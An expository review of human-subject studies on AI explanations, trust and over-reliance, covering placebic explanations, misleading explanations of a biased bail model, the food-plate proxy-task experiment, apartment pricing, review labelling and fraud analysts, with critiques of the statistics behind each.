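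One remedy is to have people rate two systems of different quality. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, an online study with 196 participants. One image classifier had 99% accuracy on test data and 80% on validation data, while the other had 95% and 90%. Newen and colleagues considered the second classifier more trustworthy because the first had probably memorised its data, and they checked whether participants trusted the second more. They think it is practically impossible to verify that trust exactly matches trustworthiness. Their check is lenient, because someone who trusts both classifiers far too much can still pass it.

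### Explanations with no content

In a social psychology experiment from the 1970s, a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher mentioned being in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". Psychologists call such an explanation *placebic* because it has the form of a reason but no content.

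*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, split into three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third read that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw the app's level of certainty about each recommendation.

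Afterwards, the participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Six of those ten agreed strongly, compared with three in the placebic group.

Behaviour changed too. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

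Eiband and colleagues present these results as descriptive because the groups were so small. If explanations made no difference, a split as large as zero out of ten against four out of ten would still occur about 9% of the time. Some of the placebic wording also gave users a little information. At mealtimes, users were told that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is vacuous, but the promise of a better result may have mattered to users, since several people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

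Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser with the help of an AI prediction. Some also saw plausible explanations with low faithfulness. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group without explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

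### A reassuring explanation of a biased model

Placebic explanations leave out the model's reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations that gave the wrong ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani surveyed 47 law students who were familiar with bail decisions. They asked which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students named race and gender most often as facts to leave out, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. Because the classifier was a set of if-then rules, they could show it to people and find out whether anyone would trust it.

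They also generated three explanations of the classifier, each a simpler-looking set of rules that imitated its outputs. *Fidelity* here is the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same output as the classifier. Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, and answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

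| What the student saw | Race and gender included? | Jail and court record included? | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% versus 70% or more. The fidelity scores differ by less than two points, so they can't explain it either. The students' written comments also show that most decided by whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They did so despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational.

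Such explanations are possible because features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that are always equal, x₁ = x₂. The classifier outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every input, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is based on a feature that the classifier never uses. In real data the correlation is only partial, but a postcode can still predict race well enough to replace it in an explanation.

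The students' judgement was sound, and would have been a good guide to the model if the explanations had been faithful. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness for themselves. Six other students could ask for further explanations, for example of how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people judge better when they can choose what to look at.

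Explanations can also make people underestimate a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. It may be reasonable to worry about a system that could be right for odd reasons, but these estimates of its accuracy were still wrong.

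### Equal satisfaction and unequal learning

Two experiments from the same research group compared ratings with what people had learned. The first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used chess puzzles built on two basic tactics, forks and pins. Workers from Mechanical Turk solved up to ten practice puzzles, in which an AI agent recommended moves after mistakes, and then up to five test puzzles alone. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third received *actionable* explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which contain something a player can reuse.

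The researchers scored each puzzle as 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. On the test, people who had received actionable explanations averaged 0.129, significantly higher than the placebic group's 0.102 (p = .024) but not significantly higher than the 0.110 averaged by the group without explanations. Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .851), and neither did ratings of how much the explanations had helped (p = .213), though the actionable group's helpfulness ratings were, if anything, lower.

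The p-value makes the test result look more reliable than it is. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up, this filter distorted the comparison. The researchers also seem to have counted each attempt as a separate observation, although the remaining 208 came from only 70 people.

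In a larger and cleaner second experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people, 63 per group, to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later means larger payments for fewer years. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the optimal age. The placebic group also read, for example, that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The actionable group read, for example, that the person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments.

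In ten further cases without explanations, the actionable group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05 and the no-explanation group by 2.87. The actionable group's error was significantly lower than the placebic group's (p = .0025), but not significantly lower than the no-explanation group's (p = .073). The actionable group did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Group membership accounted for about 6% of the variation in error, so people learned only a little even from the actionable explanations.

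The two groups that had explanations were almost equally satisfied with the agent. The gap was 0.04 standard deviations, and an equivalence test indicated that it was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale (p = .048). One of the three items in the satisfaction score is "I enjoyed the AI agent", and there is little reason for enjoyment to depend on whether an explanation is informative.

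More specific questions did somewhat better. Three items covered *explanatory power*, such as whether the explanations gave helpful insight for future cases. The actionable group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on these items. The difference was not significant, but the scores were not close enough to count as equivalent either. People who rated explanatory power highly also tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), whereas satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to error (r = −0.07).

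Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings follow a person's own performance more than the quality of the explanation. This is hard to interpret because participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer and gave their ratings at the end, so they may have judged the explanations by their own results. Ratings collected before the test would have been better evidence of whether people can tell that they have learned something.

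Placebic explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanations in either experiment, although the researchers had expected them to and the nutrition app results had suggested they would. The evidence that people will be happy with *any* explanation is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that they can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations to teach a task, so the results are relevant to learning but do not test faithfulness.

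### What ratings can add

There is a case for measuring whether people like an explanation, since it can't help anyone if nobody reads it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of a system may be how easily prospective users adopt it. They cite the developers of early medical expert systems, who found that doctors would not take a computer's diagnosis on faith. They also concede that shallow explanations may be enough to get many users to adopt a system.

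Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They say explanations could increase clinicians' appropriate trust, and eventually adoption, but researchers have yet to prove the value of this idea in practice. *Position* (2020), a short paper on comparing explanations, argues that satisfaction ratings are reasonable for one or a few explanations, but that evaluating many explanations will require better ways to assess their properties directly.

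Schuff and colleagues argue instead that ratings are useful because people's feelings can differ from their performance. They cite a classroom experiment in which students learned more from active exercises than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A teacher who saw only the test scores would not know why students resisted the active exercises.

Schuff and colleagues' own scale measures *perceived system predictability*, or how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. It has six items with seven-point answers, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Some items are about whether the person has seen enough of the system's behaviour, and others are about whether that behaviour is consistent. Schuff and colleagues narrowed 60 candidate items down to these six using six expert reviewers, interviews with 25 people and a study with 200 more. The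 study was a much stronger check than the one behind the satisfaction scale. Each person saw one of five versions of an imaginary classifier of coloured shapes, which differed in how many examples they included and how random the outputs were. These differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

Another 200 people used the scale on a working classifier that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Explanations that showed each word's importance were therefore faithful by design. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the output for new sentences and then filled in the scale.

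Participants' ratings had almost no correlation with how many outputs they predicted correctly (r = 0.05). Heatmaps led to higher ratings than bar charts of the same numbers, but the format had no significant effect on correct predictions. Trust was lower with heatmaps than with bar charts, so the subjective measures also disagreed with each other.

Schuff and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusts for trust and other factors. In that model, people who found the system more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones. Because people who found the system predictable also tended to trust it, these two associations may cancel out in the simple correlation between perceived predictability and prediction accuracy, which is close to zero. The simple correlation is the relevant figure for a researcher who has only the ratings.

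Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores in some versions of the classifier. Participants predicted these versions significantly less accurately, but rated them about as predictable as the version without noise. With the coloured shapes, people had noticed when a system was erratic. Schuff and colleagues suspect that with reviews, participants relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the system. A prediction test alone would not have shown that participants were unaware of their drop in accuracy.

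## The 2020 experiment that compared a proxy task with an actual decision

Schuff and colleagues compared ratings with predictions, but a loan officer has to make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave one group a proxy task and another an actual decision task. Both groups saw the same pictures and the same two kinds of explanation, so the researchers could check whether the same kind worked better in both tasks.

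### The plates, the AI and the two tasks

Everyone looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. The question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, such as 30%.

A simulated AI answered the same question. Buçinca and colleagues fixed its answers in advance instead of training a model, so that it was right about 18 plates and wrong about six. The mistakes always came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, though the food involved varied from person to person. Participants who were given explanations saw one kind for the first 12 questions and the other kind for the last 12, so they saw three mistakes with each.

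*Inductive* explanations showed four photographs of other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the viewer had to draw a conclusion from them. *Deductive* explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the viewer could apply general knowledge to them, such as that bacon is fatty. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a viewer could discover by comparing the photographs. In another it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, which a viewer could discover from the wrong foods in the list.

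The proxy task was a forward simulation. Participants saw a plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and were asked "What will the AI decide?" Buçinca and colleagues revealed the fat content to test people's understanding of the AI rather than their knowledge of nutrition. Nobody did this task without explanations, so the results can't be used to calculate a simulatability gain. The researchers recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept 183, excluding the rest for their answers to common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?"

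In the decision task, participants judged the plates themselves and did not see the true fat content. Of the 102 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

### Opposite preferences, equal predictions

The table compares the two kinds of explanation within each task. "Accuracy" means predicting the AI's answer in the proxy task and judging the plate correctly in the decision task. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

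| | Proxy: inductive | Proxy: deductive | Decision: inductive | Decision: deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | about 72% | about 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Accuracy on all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |

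People in the proxy task trusted the AI with inductive explanations more and preferred it, while those in the decision task favored the AI with deductive explanations on both measures. These differences were statistically significant, but average trust differed by at most a quarter of a point. In the decision task, 68% also found the AI with deductive explanations more helpful. How well people felt they understood the AI did not differ between the two.

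Predictions in the proxy task were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, even on the AI's mistakes. But in the decision task, when the AI was wrong, people judged 63% of the plates correctly with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones (p = .01), although they preferred the deductive ones.

### What average accuracy hides

Overall accuracy in the decision task barely differed between the two kinds of explanation. A person's overall accuracy with an AI's help is

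A = p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₂

where p is the share of items on which the AI is right, a₁ is the person's accuracy on those items, and a₂ is the person's accuracy on the items where the AI is wrong. In this experiment p was 0.75, so

- inductive: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.74
- deductive: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 ≈ 0.73

The 15-point gap affects only a quarter of the plates, and a 3-point gap in the other direction on the rest cancels more than half of its effect on overall accuracy. The smaller gap was not statistically significant, but it still affects the average. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the two kinds of explanation were equally useful.

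The average also depends on how often the AI is right. If people's accuracy on each type of plate stayed the same, the two kinds of explanation would produce equal averages when the AI was right 83% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, deductive explanations would produce the higher average, 77.7% to 76.5%, but people would still miss more of the AI's mistakes with them. People might treat a more accurate AI differently, so this is only an illustration.

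Because every question had two possible answers, the same figures show how often people rejected the AI's recommendation. With inductive explanations, they rejected 63% of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones, compared with 48% and 19% with deductive explanations. The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted, was therefore 37% with inductive explanations and 52% with deductive ones. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the difference averaged less than half a plate per person.

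People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation. People who saw recommendations without explanations scored 68%, and people with no help scored 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The six-point advantage from explanations is less certain than its p-value of .02 implies. The test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also report accuracy on the AI's mistakes only for the two kinds of explanation, so their results don't show whether the ingredient lists led people to accept more mistakes than the recommendations alone would have.

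### The explanation from mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People had to study the explanations to do the proxy task properly, so they preferred the kind that took less work. They rated the deductive AI as more demanding to understand than the inductive one (2.94 versus 2.79 on a five-point scale). In the decision task, people could accept a recommendation without checking the explanation. The researchers suspect that the ingredient lists seemed too demanding, so people followed the AI instead. They add that people may have thought the AI with the lists was more competent because its explanations required more thinking.

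Some evidence supports the first half of this account, since people in the proxy task did find the lists harder. The second half is a conjecture, because Buçinca and colleagues did not ask about mental demand in the decision task. People also can't have ignored the lists completely, because they rejected wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. Unaided participants did no better than chance, so much of this ability to tell good advice from bad probably came from the lists.

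It can be rational to accept advice without checking it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. The person gains more on average by accepting whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

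where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person would be right. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a plate, and a person who studied the plate would have a 70% chance. If the reward and penalty are 5 cents each and the effort is worth 2 cents, the threshold is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The person should accept the AI's answer even though their own would be more accurate. Workers in the 2020 decision task earned a flat $5, so they had little financial reason to study any particular plate.

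Two later sets of experiments support the idea that effort affects over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, again with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the AI's suggestion. These obstacles lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 57% compared with 56%, so here too it did not reflect the difference in how people handled the AI's mistakes. Bad advice still did harm. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who faced the obstacles found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

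Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied effort directly. In five experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they saved people a lot of work, either because the maze was hard or because the explanation was easy to check. They made no difference on easy mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that estimating calories from an AI's list of ingredients takes about as much effort as estimating them from the photograph. A list like that gives people little reason to check the AI's answer.

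Lack of effort may not be the only cause. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to talk through their decisions, which probably kept them fairly engaged. Explanations that scored each feature still led people to accept the AI's mistakes. Explanations by example did not, partly because they showed how the AI had done on two similar cases. When it had been wrong on both, most people noticed and became suspicious.

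The photographs of food may have helped for a similar reason. People can see that churros don't look like fries without knowing anything about nutrition, and the mismatch is evidence that the AI has made a mistake. This account overlaps with the effort account, since a visible mismatch is also easy to check, but the two suggest different remedies. A designer can make people slow down if they aren't checking explanations, but that won't help much if the explanation contains no clear sign of a mistake.

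### Eleven people thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people think aloud as they did the decision task in person. Eight preferred the inductive explanations, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences matched the proxy group's, even though the participants were doing the decision task. The researchers think talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them, as the proxy task had.

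Chance probably doesn't explain the difference from the online decision task. If only 37% of people preferred inductive explanations, as they did online, eight or more out of 11 would do so about 2% of the time. But the 11 participants were mostly graduate students in their twenties, recruited through mailing lists, so they may have differed from the Mechanical Turk workers in other ways.

The way the think-aloud participants handled mistakes is harder to reconcile with the effort account. If thinking aloud had simply made people examine the explanations more carefully, it should have helped them catch mistakes. Many thought that inductive explanations made mistakes easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more when they had those explanations, whereas the online group had agreed with them less.

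Research on thinking aloud also makes it doubtful that speaking alone turned the decision task into something like the proxy task. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people performed no differently when they only voiced their thoughts, but did better when they also had to explain them. Buçinca and colleagues had asked only for thoughts. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with 201 people in which thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test of reflective reasoning. There are exceptions, including one study in which older adults did much better on a reasoning test while thinking aloud, and none of this research concerned preferences between explanations.

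One comment suggests why people might trust a list without checking it carefully. A participant saw that the AI had correctly identified steak and concluded that "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do", although recognising steak in a photograph is poor evidence of knowing its fat content.

### Other differences between the two tasks

The two online groups differed in other ways besides whether they predicted or decided. Buçinca and colleagues recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people to the tasks at random. The proxy group earned $2 and the decision group $5. The proxy group rated their trust once per block of 12 questions and the decision group every four questions. The explanations in the decision task also included the AI's recommendation, which had to be left out of the proxy task.

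The most important difference is probably that only the proxy group knew the true fat content. Someone who knows that a plate is high in fat can check whether the four example plates look fatty too, while someone who doesn't know may prefer a list that names the ingredients. Preferences could have reversed because people had different information, even if they put in the same effort. The think-aloud group preferred inductive explanations without knowing the fat content, which is some evidence against this, but the group was small.

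Knowing the fat content also makes the prediction scores hard to interpret. A participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, because the AI was right about 18 of the 24 plates. Participants averaged 64%. On the six plates the AI got wrong, where the true answer was the wrong prediction, they scored about 40%, worse than guessing. Some may have seen what the AI had misrecognised but been unable to ignore what they knew about the plate. This would lower scores for both kinds of explanation and could hide a real difference between them. Hase and Bansal's controls make the AI right on exactly half the items and leave explanations out of the test items. A proxy task with these controls might have found a difference.

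The study also covers only one subject, which the participants knew very little about. Without help, they did no better than chance, whereas a loan officer can check a classifier's recommendation against experience. The inductive explanations were also pictures while the deductive ones were words, so the difference in how well people caught mistakes may be due to the format rather than the kind of reasoning.

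Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and that the same main results were significant, but they give no figures. The repetition makes chance a less likely explanation, although the reversal in preferences was already too large to attribute to chance (comparing 62% of 183 people with 37% of 65 gives p < .001). Because the differences in pay, information and recruitment were also repeated, the repetition can't show which of them mattered.

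### In what sense the proxy task misled

The experiment supports the claim that two explanations can score equally on a prediction test and still differ in how well they protect people from bad advice. The explanations tied on the prediction test and on overall accuracy in the decision task, but they differed by 15 points in how well people caught the AI's mistakes. Because the prediction scores were tied, the experiment does not show that prediction tests favor the wrong explanation.

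The experiment also supports the claim that people's preferences during a proxy task may not carry over to a decision. But the proxy group happened to prefer the inductive explanations, which were better for catching mistakes. A developer who followed the ratings from the more realistic task would have chosen the explanations that let more mistakes through. The evidence against relying on ratings is more direct than the evidence against prediction tests, because it comes from the same 65 people doing the same task.

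Researchers still use forward simulation, and some defend it as a minimum standard. Baer and colleagues accept that success on a proxy task need not carry over to decisions, but argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions if they can't help people predict the AI even in a controlled setting. The food experiment is not a fair test of that standard, even though people given inductive explanations predicted the AI's mistakes less often than a coin toss would have and still caught 63% of them when making their own decisions. Knowing the true fat content probably lowered the prediction scores.

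## Whether predicting the model helps people decide

Because the two groups in the food experiment differed, its mismatch between predicting and deciding may have been specific to that set-up. Experiments on apartment prices, reviews, fraud, mazes and sleep recordings give a better idea of whether it was. Only the apartment experiments include a prediction test. The others test whether decisions improve with the kinds of explanation that researchers often judge by prediction tests or ratings.

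### Accuracy, complementary performance and reliance

The simplest outcome is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. If a loan officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with a classifier's help, the help was worth something. But if the classifier alone is right 90% of the time, the bank would make fewer mistakes without the officer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore look for *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either is alone. (This is Gagan Bansal. Mohit Bansal co-wrote the simulation tests with students.)

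They listed eight earlier studies in which people did better with an AI that explained itself, but people working with the AI never did better than the AI alone. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone detected them 87% of the time. The list also includes the food experiment.

The counterpart of over-reliance is *under-reliance*, rejecting a right recommendation. Both affect whether a team is complementary. With p, a₁ and a₂ as in the formula for the food experiment, the team beats the AI only if

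(1 − p) · a₂ > p · (1 − a₁)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share in which they spoil a correct answer. If the classifier is right about 90 of 100 applicants, an officer who corrects half of its ten mistakes can wrongly overrule at most four of the other 90 decisions and still do better than the classifier alone. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for the person to correct, so it takes fewer needless corrections to cancel the benefit.

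A raw over-reliance rate can mislead, because someone who ignores the AI and guesses on yes-or-no questions will still agree with about half of its mistakes. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's recommendation, to check whether it changed their minds.

### The same people predicting and deciding

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had the same people predict a model's output and then make decisions with the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

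The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw the model as a black box, with its coefficients hidden. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

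For each test apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, uₘ the guess about it and uₐ the final estimate, then

simulation error = |m − uₘ| and deviation = |m − uₐ|

Ten of the 12 test apartments were ordinary. On these, a small deviation from the model's predictions was desirable because the model was more accurate than the people. In the figures that Bansal and colleagues took from this work, people with the model were off by $232,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without it and $200,000 for the model alone.

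The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and priced both much too high, so a large deviation was desirable. The two-bathroom apartment was the exception mentioned above, because the two versions of the model gave it different prices.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting it. But on ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who used the eight-feature black box (p = .5). On the unusual three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't (p = .003). Being better at predicting the model therefore didn't help people on ordinary apartments, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting its mistake on the unusual one. A second experiment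 gave the same results with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country.

This is stronger evidence of a gap than the food experiment, because differences between a prediction group and a decision group can't explain it. Still, the evidence about large mistakes comes from very few apartments. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it has no true price, although people without a model valued it lower. The two-bathroom apartment was real, and people who saw coefficients made larger errors on its price too.

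### Why seeing the model made errors harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price as their guess of its prediction.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they heard of any model, and later revised their estimates. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*:

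|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ is the revised one. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave no more weight to the transparent two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the two large errors.

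The fourth experiment had 800 participants and did not ask them to guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. Half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's coefficients again corrected the model less than people who did not. With the warning, they no longer did significantly worse on either of two unusual apartments (p = .996 and p = .101). This supports the view that distraction was at least part of the cause.

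In a pilot for the third experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients began to give first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned to price apartments as the model did. That would count as success in a simulation test, but it also makes their judgment a less independent check on the model.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

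If an AI is much better than the people it advises, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it. Bansal and colleagues removed the AI's advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which participants labelled as positive or negative, and 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

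The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument, which the researchers supplied because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

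When people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, they labelled 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy, which was 88% on the beer reviews when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer.

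The average again combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants easily recognised the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

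They also tried *adaptive* explanations, which argued for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on the doubtful cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. On the reviews, the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 doubtful cases in each set, so distrusting it on all of them would have lost more correct answers than it gained.

When one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, 53% of participants on the beer task found the explanations useful, compared with 38% when LIME chose them, but accuracy did not rise significantly. In a sample of written accounts, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others said the highlights helped them skim.

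### Fraud analysts on real transactions

Professionals might get more from an explanation than crowdworkers do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three experienced fraud analysts and real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each purchase for risk and automatically approves or blocks the clear cases. Analysts review the uncertain ones.

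The analysts judged 200 purchases from the transaction data alone and another 200 from the data and the risk score. They then judged 300 with each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, which divides credit for the model's score among the input features.

Their accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score, and between 57% and 60% with the score and an explanation. Half of the purchases in the sample were fraudulent, so 51% was about what guessing would achieve. The explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost with the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

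In a follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) made the test more like the analysts' job. They restored the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and let analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The same three analysts took part, and each condition covered 500 purchases that were new to the analyst judging them.

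The researchers also measured the financial cost of wrong decisions. They used transaction data and the analysts' advice to estimate that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, while blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80. The $80 figure allows for the chance that the customer pays another way or returns later. *Percent dollar regret* is the total lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

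| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
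| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the three explanation methods significantly changed dollar regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Explanations built from random features, or from irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address, led to about the same results as the real ones.

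Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, higher than any accuracy in the table, and would catch no fraud. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest dollar regret, though neither difference was significant.

The analysts were significantly more confident with real explanations than with random or irrelevant features. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. Their confidence therefore reflected the quality of the explanations to some extent, but the real explanations did not improve their decisions.

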